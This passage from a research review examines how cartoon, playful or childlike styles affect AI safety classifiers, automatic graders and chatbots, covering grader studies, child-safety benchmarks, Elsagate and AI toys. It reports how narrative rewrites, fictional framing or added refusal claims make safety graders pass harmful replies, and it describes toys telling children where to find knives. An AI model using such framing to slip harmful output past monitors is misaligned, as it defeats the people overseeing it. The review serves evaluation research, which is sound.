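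Any measurement of cartoon style will also depend heavily on the classifier used. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers' judgments of 400 generated pictures with the safe or unsafe labels agreed by two people. The filter supplied with Stable Diffusion matched the human labels for 59.0% of the pictures, Unsafe Diffusion for 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API for 89.2%. Stable Diffusion's filter did well on sexual pictures in the UnsafeBench study, so its low score here may largely reflect other kinds of harm that it wasn't designed to detect.

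Classifiers may agree about which group of pictures is worse even when they disagree about how many are unsafe. *No Safe Dose* (2026) examines how unsafe training data affects image generators. In one comparison, the share of pictures labelled unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% depending on the classifier, but the pattern across seven training conditions was almost the same for all of them. A researcher studying cartoons could also check whether several classifiers agree on the direction of an effect, but agreement would be weaker evidence there because all the classifiers might have been trained on photographs and share the same weakness.

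In some systems, the picture hardly influences the decision. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested image editors, which alter a picture that the user supplies. In the hate category, OpenAI's GPT editor allowed 65.9% of the safe pictures and 68.1% of the unsafe ones. The gap was much larger in the sexual category, where the GPT editor allowed 60.4% of the safe pictures and 14.8% of the unsafe ones, and Google's Gemini allowed 65.2% and 24.4%. The paper suggests that sexual content is the exception because developers have used classifiers for it for more than a decade.

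If an image editor treats hateful and harmless pictures alike, redrawing a hateful picture as a cartoon can hardly make the editor more lenient. Its verdict might stay the same across styles only because it failed to detect the harm in either version. A test of cartoon style should therefore first confirm that the editor detects the harm in the photograph.

### Twelve styles of training picture

One recent experiment seems to show that visual style makes little difference to safety. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision models on threatening pictures, such as dark rooms with warning signs and surveillance cameras. The training questions were neutral, such as what a picture showed, and the answers contained no refusals or safety advice. The researchers expected repeated exposure to such scenes alone to make the models more cautious.

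Yang and colleagues tested whether the style of these pictures mattered by training one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, twelve times, each time on 50 pictures in a single style. They then gave the model harmful requests printed as text inside images and used GPT-4o to grade the safety of its responses. The model complied with 35.6% of the requests before training and between 11.2% and 13.7% afterwards. The rate was 12.8% after training on photorealistic pictures and 12.6% after training on abstract ones. The researchers conclude that the safety effect comes from what a picture depicts, not how it looks.

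This result concerns the pictures used to train the model, not the pictures it has to judge. Every version of the model took the same test, using images that contained printed requests. The model never had to decide whether a threatening scene was harmful, or judge the same scene as both a photograph and a drawing. It could learn equally well from photographs and paintings and still overlook a threat in a cartoon. The test images resemble the comics that carried text requests, because in both the harm lies in what the text asks for, not in what the picture depicts.

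The twelve styles also covered a limited range. None was cartoon, anime or childlike, and several, such as "professional", "casual" and "vintage", don't clearly describe a way of drawing. All the picture prompts specified an ominous mood, whereas a cute cartoon usually changes the mood as well as the drawing style, so the model might learn something different from it.

The twelve results may also have been so similar because some or all of the improvement came from practice at giving short, factual answers. The comparison has no run with harmless pictures to test this. In another part of the study, Yang and colleagues suggest that concise training answers help the model produce short refusals. If this practice was the main cause of the improvement, the style of the pictures would make no difference.

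A more relevant version of the experiment would train a model on threatening photographs and then test it on cartoons of similar threats. If it recognised the threats in cartoons as reliably as in new photographs, that would be good evidence that its harm judgments carry over between styles.

### Rules for photorealistic and drawn people

Some developers want their systems to treat photographs and drawings differently, at least for pictures of people. For the first version of Sora, OpenAI's policy was to reject uploads showing realistic children but allow animated, cartoon or sketched children if the images were not sexual. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI restricted uploads showing photorealistic people at launch and blocked videos of real people who had not agreed to the use of their likeness.

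The rules for still images are similar. A company statement quoted in *Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation* describes tighter limits for images of real people, especially on nudity and graphic violence. OpenAI named heightened realism as the new safety challenge for both ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its successor, Images 2.5, because it could make deepfakes more convincing.

These rules mostly protect the person shown, or viewers who might mistake the picture for a real event. They don't establish that drawn violence is harmless. Stella Biderman, a researcher at EleutherAI, made a similar distinction when Vice asked about Meta's stickers. Biderman saw no apparent harm in giving non-photorealistic joke stickers to people who wanted them, but saw possible harm in photorealistic images that someone could use as revenge porn, and in violent pictures repeatedly shown to people who hadn't looked for them.

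Rules about real people and rules about photorealism often overlap, but they cover different sets of images. A caricature of a politician shows a real person in a drawn style, while a generated portrait can show an invented person in a photorealistic one. A cartoon of a real person may therefore avoid a restriction that covers only photorealistic uploads. A restriction on likenesses should still apply to the cartoon as long as viewers can recognise the person.

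Sora 2's published results separate likenesses from other content in one area, sexual content. The system blocked 98.4% of unsafe sexual content that used someone's likeness and 96.0% of such content that didn't. It also correctly allowed slightly more of the harmless content when a likeness was involved (97.6% against 96.2%). Stricter rules for real people therefore did not obviously lead to more needless blocking, though the two sets of prompts may have differed in difficulty.

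OpenAI's biology policy, by contrast, covers pictures in every style. OpenAI developed it for Images 2.0 after an expert judged that a few test pictures about dangerous biological substances were accurate enough to help a novice.

OpenAI reports its results for Sora 2, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 by type of harm or by model, with no separate figures for drawings and photographs. Those figures would not be difficult to produce, because Images 2.5 can change a picture's style while keeping more of its details than earlier versions did. OpenAI could use it to make matched pairs of drawings and photographs from ordinary test pictures.

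For the first version of Sora, OpenAI published one result that separates realistic from drawn content. OpenAI tested a classifier for detecting children on nearly 5,000 pictures. Under its policy, the classifier was supposed to flag only realistic images of children.

| Picture shows | Number of pictures | Flagged as a child | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% |
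| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 30.8% |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 2.6% |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 0.7% |

(The shares come from OpenAI's counts, because the system card appears to swap the accuracy figures for the two groups of adults.)

The classifier responded to style, flagging realistic children about three times as often as fictitious ones, but it still gave many drawings that OpenAI meant to allow the verdict intended for photographs. Fictitious children accounted for 323 of its 366 false alarms, or 88%. Someone trying to animate a harmless cartoon of a child could have the upload rejected about three times in ten. In the oil-painting experiment, by contrast, an artistic style led classifiers to miss pictures that the researchers considered unsafe.

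## Automatic safety graders and the style of what they grade

Text graders can also react to style, which could affect most of the compliance rates above because automatic graders produced them. In the humour study, models tended to answer jokes with jokes, so the grader in an experiment that compares plain and playful requests usually has to compare plain and playful replies too.

A grader can miss a harmful reply or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. If it makes each error at the same rate in both registers, a real difference between the registers will look smaller than it is but keep its direction. If the tone of the reply changes the error rates, the grader can hide a real difference or create a false one.

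### Harmful replies retold as stories

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, March 2025) tested graders on the same replies in different styles. The test started with 100 replies that people had already labelled, half of them harmful. A language model, instructed to keep the meaning and the keywords, rewrote each reply as a bullet-point list, a formal news story and a literary narrative. People then labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched for every list and narrative and for 99% of the news stories.

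The table shows how four open graders handled the original replies and the narratives, in per cent.

| Grader | Missed, original | Missed, narrative | False alarms, original | False alarms, narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12 | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 70 | 10 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 18 |

The share of harmful replies missed rose by 24 percentage points for HarmBench, 20 for ShieldGemma and 10 for WildGuard, although the paper's text gives 12 for WildGuard where its table gives 10. Each rate is based on only 50 replies, so WildGuard's rise amounts to five replies. These three graders also raised fewer false alarms about narratives, so the style made them more likely to judge replies safe in general, whereas Llama Guard 3 became less likely to do so.

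The effect appeared in the formal news style as well as in storytelling. HarmBench missed 24% of the harmful replies in the news style, twice as many as in the original style. The lists changed each grader's misses by at most one reply.

The human labels were only "harmful" or "harmless". A narrative could make a method harder to use by surrounding it with description and still count as harmful. Some of the extra misses may therefore be due to less usable content as well as tone. The one harmful narrative the paper prints is also ominous throughout, so it's a poor example of a playful reply.

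### How a grader can hide a real rise

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 plain requests and to 30 of the same requests when they are worded playfully, a true rise of 10 percentage points. Suppose also that the model matches the tone of each request, and that the HarmBench grader treats playful replies as it treated the narratives.

For the plain requests, the grader catches 88% of the 20 harmful replies (17.6) and wrongly flags 22% of the 80 harmless ones (another 17.6), so the measured compliance rate is 35.2%. For the playful requests, it catches 64% of the 30 harmful replies (19.2) and wrongly flags 14% of the 70 harmless ones (9.8), so the measured rate is 29.0%. The researcher would report that playfulness made the model safer, even though the true rate of harmful replies rose from 20% to 30%. Even with no false alarms, the measured rise would be only 1.6 points, from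 17.6% to 19.2%.

The same calculation for all four graders gives very different results:

| Grader | Plain (%) | Playful (%) | Apparent change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20.0 | 30.0 | +10.0 |
| HarmBench | 35.2 | 29.0 | −6.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 18.0 | 11.8 | −6.2 |
| WildGuard | 29.2 | 30.6 | +1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.8 | 42.0 | +13.2 |

Real experiments probably produce fewer false alarms than this, because many of the harmless replies are flat refusals, which are easy to grade.

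Researchers can correct for this distortion if they know the grader's error rates for each register. They subtract the false-alarm rate from the measured rate, then divide by one minus the sum of the miss and false-alarm rates. For HarmBench's playful figure, that is (0.29 − 0.14) ÷ (1 − 0.36 − 0.14), which gives the true rate of 30%. Finding the error rates requires hand-labelled replies in both registers. Even *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, which includes a large grader audit, doesn't report separate error rates for comics and plain requests.

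### Tone alone, and tone with a claim

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (September 2026) avoided the problem of diluted content by leaving each reply unchanged and adding a fixed passage before or after it. They took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench's public records, wrote nine passages to add, and tested eight graders, one of which was a simple keyword search. Because the reply itself stayed the same, they counted any change from a correct verdict to a wrong one as an error caused by the added passage.

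Five of the additions changed only the tone, for example by moralising or expressing concern. The other four also made a claim, such as that the model was declining the request or that the material was for a course.

Tone alone had little effect. It changed 2.1% of correct verdicts for GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% for Llama Guard 4, the two weakest graders, and no more than 0.6% for any other language model. The two higher figures are several times those graders' noise floors, but Zhou and colleagues call them only suggestive because the individual effects were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

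Claims had a much larger effect on some graders. When the addition claimed to refuse, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe" (58 of 291), while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.4%. Llama Guard 4 changed at most 12.3%, in response to the claim about a course. The additions had almost no effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. None of the nine changed more than 1.2% of its verdicts, and 1.5% of replies got a different verdict when it graded them again. Grading each reply three times and taking the majority verdict helped GPT-4o-mini little, reducing its worst result only to 18.2%.

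A hand check of 100 changed verdicts confirmed 90 as grader errors. In the other ten, the benchmark had labelled a harmful reply as a refusal.

An earlier study, *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), found a similar contrast using 11 language models to judge which of two replies was safer. Ending a reply with a chatty offer of further help changed one model's share of wins over another by at most 2 points. Opening with an apology that claimed to refuse changed it by more than 2 points for nine of the 11 graders, and by 15 points for GPT-4 Turbo. The chatty ending is the closest of these additions to a warm style, but it isn't purely a matter of tone, because models often offer other help after refusing.

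Playful replies can differ from plain ones in tone, in what they claim, or in both. Jokes change the tone, while a statement that the reply is only joking, or that everything in it is make-believe, also makes a claim about how seriously to take the content. If these results carry over, jokes alone would mislead few graders, but a statement that the content is make-believe could seriously mislead some of them. In an experiment with bedtime stories, researchers might then attribute a grader's response to the childlike voice when the fictional pretext caused it.

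The figure of about 2% may still be too low for playful replies. Zhou and colleagues added a passage at the edge of an ordinary reply, but a playful reply is usually playful throughout. This makes it more like the narratives in *Know Thy Judge*, which caused many more errors.

### Harmful stories labelled as evasions

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) shows how a grader can miss compliance. Eight graders sorted the same 900 replies into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 1.0% of the replies as compliance, and gpt-oss-20b labelled 24.8%.

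The graders disagreed on replies to requests with a fictional framing. The study's reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had labelled 26 of these replies as compliance. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B agreed on none, Llama 3.3 70B agreed on two, and gpt-oss-20b agreed on all 26. The grading instructions defined evasion partly as retreating into fiction without giving harmful detail. The smaller graders seem to have responded to the fiction and overlooked the harmful detail.

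The reference grader may also have made mistakes, so agreement with it doesn't prove a grader right. When people labelled a sample of the replies, they found more compliance than it did (27.1% against 16.5%, weighted to represent the whole set). This suggests that the reference grader was too lenient and that the small graders were even more lenient.

This result affects how to interpret the humour study, which also used Llama 3.3 70B as the grader and in which many of the joking requests came from a goat or a chicken. If the grader marked harmful joking replies as safe, jokes had a larger effect than the published rates show. This may not have happened, because Cisneros-Velarde's grading instructions were different and not all the replies were fictional.

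High overall agreement can hide the problem. Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of a second set of 900 replies as compliance, yet it agreed with the reference grader 78.0% of the time because most of the replies were refusals. Similarly, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that the HarmBench grader performed strongly on two human-labelled collections, although it had the largest rise in misses when replies became narratives.

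### The wording of the grader's instructions

A grader's verdict depends on its instructions as well as on the reply. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (April 2026), Zhang wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The grader used each version to judge six models' replies to 400 HarmBench requests.

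Across 12 versions of the grader's instructions, DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points. The versions differed in whether the grader examined each claim separately and whether it was told to act as an expert. Those choices mattered less than ordinary rewording, which changed DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 20.1 points when both choices were held fixed.

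Most of the disagreement concerned copyright, where the rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category. Even a 5-point difference would be enough to hide some register effects, such as Llama 3.3 70B's rise from 5% to 8% on joking requests. This problem affects a study that uses one set of instructions throughout less than a comparison between studies with different instructions. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows that the versions give different results but not which is most accurate.

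Better instructions can make a grader less sensitive to style. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a shorter rubric with instructions to ignore tone and framing and look only for specific, actionable harmful content. With this rubric, the added claim of refusal changed 1.7% of the model's correct verdicts, down from 19.9%, and none of the nine additions changed more than 2.3%. The original rubric also included an instruction to judge content over tone and a warning about refusals followed by harmful detail, so a general reminder was evidently not enough.

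A rubric that counts only actionable content as harmful works better for harmful instructions than for harmful depictions. A demeaning joke may contain nothing anyone could act on, and a grader that followed this rubric strictly would pass it.

Another remedy is to train safety classifiers to give consistent verdicts on paraphrases of the same text. After *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) did this, the classifiers changed their labels less often when a text was reworded, and their accuracy on standard tests stayed the same or improved in most cases.

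### Error rates in the MLCommons benchmark

Large, carefully built benchmarks have high grader error rates too. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 release that combines several graders and tests them against human labels for 859 replies. The combination missed 16.4% of the harmful replies and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. This was the best balance among the combinations tested, given that the team chose to put more weight on avoiding misses than on avoiding false alarms.

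Maple and colleagues report that narrative and other unusual formats are harder for both automatic graders and trained people to assess. They warn that grading errors may differ between attacks and between test conditions, in which case comparing two conditions won't cancel them out. They also left one category of attack, content framing and deception, out of the results because the graders couldn't assess it reliably.

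The benchmark's main result is a rise in unsafe replies from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. We can't use these error rates to work out how much of that 7.57-point rise is real. A grader that flagged 37.9% of all harmless replies would produce an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, even for a perfectly safe model. Both of the benchmark's rates are well below that, so the 859 labelled replies must have been harder to grade than the benchmark's replies as a whole.

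False alarms distort any-of-n rates most. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies at random, a model that safely answers ten wordings of every request will appear to have failed on about 40% of the requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in attacks that generate many replies and keep any that a grader flags. People labelled 6,642 flagged replies, and many were harmless. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other graders did only slightly better than chance on average. However, the selection left out the easy refusals that make up much of an ordinary test.

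### Joking and cheerful replies

None of these studies used cute or childlike replies. The narratives were literary, most of the additions that changed only the tone were solemn, and fiction in a reply isn't necessarily playful.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HumorReject*, trained two models to deflect harmful requests with jokes, then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade 200 of the replies as safe or unsafe. The graders disagreed on nine. Six people judged those nine, and five of the six sided with Claude more often than with GPT-4o. The low disagreement is mildly reassuring, but nearly all of the jokes were harmless, so the comparison can't show how often either grader would miss harm in a funny reply. It also wouldn't reveal any reply that both graders got wrong.

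Graders can miss harmful replies when wordplay also disguises the content. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven graders on Chinese replies. All seven caught a smaller share of the harmful replies when the requests used acrostics. No grader had both the fewest misses and the fewest false alarms.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested cheerfulness more directly, but on models that grade quality rather than safety. These models chose the better of two answers by giving each a probability. When the better answer was given an emotional tone (cheerful, sad, angry or fearful), a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Both answers were correct, and the better one was supposed to be clearer. Emotional language may well make a maths solution less clear, so some of the changed verdicts were arguably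 reasonable. A cheerful tone would not make it reasonable for a safety grader to pass a harmful method.

Zhou and colleagues' design would suit a test of cute replies. A researcher could put pet names or nursery language around the same 600 replies, without claiming that anything was a joke or a story, and count how many verdicts changed.

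## Childlike language, child users and content made for children

Most of the changes in judgment described so far look like mistakes, because a joke or a rhyme doesn't affect how much harm an answer could do. But a system has a reason to take childlike language into account, because an answer that is fine for an adult may harm a small child. A message in short, misspelt sentences may come from a seven-year-old, and a story in a picture-book style will probably reach one.

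### Relaxing and taking more care

If the request about the padlocked shed is written in a childlike voice, it might sound so innocent that a chatbot explains a method it would have withheld from someone who asked plainly. Or the chatbot might be more cautious and suggest asking a grown-up, because a child could be alone near sharp tools and weedkiller.

A chatbot might become more permissive or more cautious in response to childlike language. A flip rate would count both as changes caused by register, although they cause different problems. If the chatbot becomes more permissive, an adult can get past its refusals by imitating a child, and a real child gets dangerous information. If it becomes more cautious, an adult who enjoys baby talk gets a less useful answer.

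A model that relaxes when a request sounds childlike is assuming the request is harmless, while one that takes more care is assuming the writer is young. The second assumption is more reasonable, although adults can fake a childlike voice and many children don't use one. Arif and colleagues noticed that many of the questions they collected for their child-safety benchmark had no obvious sign of a child. A system that takes care only when it detects childlike wording will therefore miss many child users.

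### Conversations with simulated children

Arif and colleagues used 500 pairs of questions, one with hints of a child and one without, on topics from bullying and self-harm to why the sky is blue. In a third condition, the question kept its plain wording, but a separate instruction said the child was aged seven to eleven. A grading model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored replies from 13 models on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows averages across the models, calculated from the paper's figures.

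| Score | No sign of age | Hint of a child | Age stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | 3.89 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| Fit with the child's stage of development | 2.30 | 3.52 | 4.69 |
| Setting boundaries | 2.70 | 3.56 | 4.47 |
| Average, with emotional support and moral guidance | 2.96 | 3.85 | 4.63 |

On average, the hint led to more care. It raised content safety, the score closest to a harm judgment, by 0.35 points. It raised developmental fit more, by 1.22 points, so the main change was in how the models explained things. Content safety improved for 12 of the 13 models and dropped by only 0.08 for the other, Llama 3.2 3B.

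The hints contained more than childlike wording. In one pair, the hint added a story about a school friend's drawing to a plain question about whether a kind lie is acceptable. The models could have responded to the extra details, to the sign that a child was asking, or to the voice. The study has no version with the same details in an adult's words, which would help separate these explanations. But stating the age without any childlike wording improved the average score almost twice as much as the hint did, which suggests that knowing the user's age matters more than the voice.

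Taking the child into account improved the replies in some ways and worsened them in others. With the hint, the share that enabled bad behaviour or escalated a situation inappropriately fell from 13.5% to 10.2%, but the share with factual errors rose from 3.4% to 7.6%. Of the replies to questions about self-harm, 83.8% were refusals that lacked adequate guidance. A test that only counted refusals would have scored these as safe.

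Arif and colleagues also had a language model play a child for five turns of conversation. Several of the weaker models gave worse replies as the conversation went on, mainly because they refused in more generic terms and offered less emotional support, rather than because they let more harmful content through. Stating the child's age raised scores but did not significantly slow the decline.

Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) used language closer to a young child's in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*. They had a language model play children in four age bands, the youngest six to eight and the oldest 15 to 17. For the youngest band, they told it to use a small vocabulary, no capital letters and phonetic spelling. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 talked to these simulated children, and GPT-4o graded the replies on nine aspects of safety.

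On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the four models averaged 0.715 with the youngest children and 0.797 with those aged nine to eleven. Murali and colleagues report this as a drop of 11.5%, though it is 10.3% of the higher score. They conclude that safety training is fitted too closely to the language of older users and misses risks in simple sentences.

The study didn't include simulated adults, so it can't show that a childlike request gets a worse reply than an adult version of the same request. The grading was also stricter for younger children. For example, the phrase "meet up" counted as high-risk in replies to children aged six to eight, but not in replies to teenagers aged 15 to 17. The weights for the nine aspects varied with age too, but this had little effect. Applying the weights for the two youngest age bands to the models' average scores gives 0.756 and 0.763, a difference of less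 than a tenth of the reported gap.

Neither benchmark tests whether models are less strict about harm when a request sounds childlike. A direct test would word the same harmful request as an adult would and as a child would, then grade both replies by the same standard.

### When a child reports harm

A child's message can also reveal that the child is in danger. Egal and Taskin (2026) found in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* that safety filters generally have no label for this. They examined 174 categories from 17 safety frameworks, including Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation tool and several child-safety benchmarks. Of the 144 definitions clear enough to classify, 104 describe a model's output, 25 describe the user's intentions, and 15 describe the user's situation or the effect on the user. None covers a child who mentions that someone else is hurting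 them.

In August 2026, Egal and Taskin sent five invented messages of this kind to six chat products, including ChatGPT and Grok. None of the 30 replies included an open, non-leading follow-up question, the kind recommended for interviewing children. The products did best with a message in which a child reported the abuse of a friend and asked how to keep it secret. All six recognised the harm and refused. However, the two researchers initially disagreed on the scores for all six replies, so this result depends on how they settled their disagreement.

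They didn't test adult versions of the messages, and an adult who mentioned violence at home in passing might get equally poor replies.

The audit identifies a practical obstacle to taking more care. When one of these classifiers flags a message, the system blocks it, filters it or refuses, which could silence a child who needs help. Alerting a parent could make things worse if the parent is responsible for the harm. A more sensitive classifier would also flag many ordinary complaints about being told off.

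### Innocent-looking requests and one alarming word

Models may take more care with young users mainly when a request sounds dangerous. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) tested six models on 118 requests, each with a note that the user was a teenager. Of these, 43 were about subjects such as sex and substance use, and 75 asked for film or television recommendations. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the tested models, judged whether each reply was suitable for a teenager.

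Misra and colleagues then replaced a word or phrase such as "engaging" or "cozy" in each recommendation request with "explicit", "naughty" or "vulgar". The table shows the percentage of unsuitable replies.

| Model | Sex or substance use | Film or TV, original | With "explicit" | With "naughty" | With "vulgar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 60.0 | 45.3 | 44.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.6 | 33.3 | 90.7 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
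| Gemma 12B | 11.6 | 85.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.7 | 58.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 80.0 | 46.7 | 22.7 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60.5 | 94.7 | 74.7 | 56.0 | 65.3 |

All six models did worse on the innocent-looking requests, although the gap for Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. Qwen3.5-27B gave no unsuitable replies about sex or substance use, but 80.0% of its replies to recommendation requests were unsuitable. The grader rejected any recommendation with an adult rating, and suggesting an adult-rated film is a milder mistake than helping a teenager obtain drugs. But five of the six models gave unsuitable recommendations more than half the time, even though they had been told the user's age.

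Adding "explicit" or "naughty" reduced the share of unsuitable replies for five of the six models, by up to 57.3 percentage points. The reduction for Claude Haiku 4.5 was not statistically significant. Gemini 3 Flash gave a much higher share of unsuitable replies with all three words.

The alarming word changes the request, because a teenager who asks for an explicit film is asking for adult material. The improvement in most of the models therefore doesn't necessarily show that they gave more weight to the user's age. The grader counted a refusal as suitable, and a check of two models found that they went from almost always recommending something to refusing much more often. Most of the improvement came from these refusals rather than from better choices of film. Gemini 3 Flash may have taken the word literally and recommended what the user asked for.

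Individual verdicts also changed more than the averages show. With "vulgar", Claude Haiku 4.5's rate barely moved, but across the 75 requests, 18 replies became unsuitable and 16 became suitable. Some of this may be ordinary variation. Swapping one neutral word for another would give a baseline, but Misra and colleagues didn't report that comparison.

In two of the models, they also copied the internal numbers for the changed word from one version of a request into the other. This affected the replies only when it was done in the early layers, the first stages of processing. Misra and colleagues take this to suggest that the models react more to the word itself than to the wider context. However, copying a word's numbers that early is much like swapping the word, so the test adds little to the main result.

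None of these requests used childlike wording, because a note supplied the age. The results still suggest that if alarming words are what make a model careful, small children who don't know those words may get less protection. This fits an example from Murali and colleagues, in which a simulated child of six to eight described a stomach ache in simple words that hinted at a risk of overdose. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave ordinary advice about medicines, while GPT-5 urged the child to tell a grown-up.

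### Elsagate and cartoon slapstick

A childlike style can call for more care with content too, because familiar characters attract small children. The best-known example is Elsagate, named after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*. The name became a popular hashtag in 2017, when people drew attention to YouTube videos that showed Elsa, Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and other characters in violent, sexual or disgusting situations. The videos often had innocent-looking thumbnails, and some reached YouTube Kids. Ishikawa, Bollis and Avila (2019), in *Combating the Elsagate Phenomenon*, report that such channels had existed since 2014, but found no reliable evidence about who made the videos or why.

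Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, had people label 4,797 videos. Under their rules, a video suitable only for older children counted as "disturbing" if it targeted toddlers and "irrelevant" if it didn't. Cartoon characters and nursery rhymes are among the signs that a video targets toddlers, so a childlike style can reasonably make a harm judgment stricter here.

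The researchers trained a classifier on each video's title, tags, thumbnail and viewing statistics. It was 84.3% accurate at separating appropriate videos from inappropriate ones, but labelling every video appropriate would have been 71.9% accurate. When the classifier used all four original labels, which also included "suitable" and "restricted", its accuracy was only 64.0%. People also found the labels hard to apply, and agreement among the annotators was only moderate, at 0.60 out of a possible 1.

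Ordinary slapstick made disturbing videos harder to identify. Papadamou and colleagues used a Google tool to look for violence in video thumbnails. In searches for ordinary children's cartoons, every video with a violent thumbnail was suitable by their rules. When they checked some of these thumbnails, they found mild cartoon violence, such as Tom hitting Jerry. In searches for Elsagate material, 60.0% of the videos with violent thumbnails were disturbing. Cartoon violence is therefore a useful warning sign, but a filter that blocked all of it would also block many ordinary cartoons.

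YouTube's own measures missed most of the disturbing videos. Only 20.5% had gone offline by May 2019, although the videos in this group were 942 days old on average by then. Papadamou and colleagues also simulated a toddler who searched for something suitable and then clicked on recommendations at random. They estimated a 3.5% chance of reaching an inappropriate video within ten clicks.

Ishikawa and colleagues analysed the videos themselves, using still frames and motion. They took networks already trained on a general image collection, then trained them further on cartoons alone, which reduces the problem of applying a filter designed for photographs to drawings. Their best model was 95.3% accurate at first and 92.6% on videos collected about seven months later. Another fell from 96.1% to 62.0% on the later videos, so high accuracy on one collection did not guarantee that a model had learned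 to recognise disturbing content.

Even the better model may have relied partly on production quality. The Elsagate videos came from channels that Reddit users had reported, and the harmless ones came from official channels such as Disney's. Most of the mistakes involved nursery rhymes and counting songs, which appeared in both groups but looked much better made in the harmless one. Other mistakes involved ordinary cartoons with fights, accidents and naughty behaviour.

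Both studies predate generators that can produce polished cartoon videos from a text description. A detector that relies on crude animation as a warning sign could miss an AI-made children's video that looks professional but has the same disturbing content.

### AI toys with a friendly voice

With AI toys, the system itself has a childlike manner, and the user is often a child. Companies market these toys for children aged three to 12, but most of the toys use the same kind of language model as chatbots for adults. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four of them for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. Some discussed sexual topics at length or offered advice on where a child could find matches or knives. The toys' safeguards varied in quality and sometimes failed completely.

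PIRG tested seven toys a year later and found similar problems. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), a stuffed panda listed ten places to find knives at home and explained how to light a match, with a safety reminder. Both the panda and a toy rabbit gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters became less reliable as conversations continued. In Arif and colleagues' longer conversations, by contrast, the weaker models mainly became less supportive.

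*AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on an NBC News test of another toy, a plush cat that the seller advertised for children as young as three. The cat gave graphic accounts of historical atrocities. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their online stores.

Much of this material would be acceptable in a reply to an adult. Adults usually know where their kitchen knives are, and a history student may need a factual account of a massacre. The toys' replies were not careful enough for a child, even though the makers knew that children would use the toys and didn't need to infer age from the wording.

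These tests don't show that a cute persona makes a model judge harm less strictly. That would require asking the same model the same questions with and without the persona, and the reports describe no such comparison. A friendly voice could still make bad advice more harmful, because a child might be more likely to trust it. Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay warned about such false trust in a statement quoted in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025).

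A toy can also give a safety response that makes no sense. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a crisis message about self-harm. A grader that looked only for harmful content might well pass that reply, even though the reply would not help a three-year-old.

The nonprofit Common Sense Media advises against AI toys for children under five and recommends "extreme caution" for those aged six to 13 (Klein, *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, 2026). In Britain, 52 members of the Commons and the Lords want shops to stop selling toys with built-in chatbots until there is proof of their safety (Mortimer, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*, 2026). Consumer advocates in the United States are asking states to ban them (Common Dreams, *AI Toys Talking to Kids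 About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand*, 2026).

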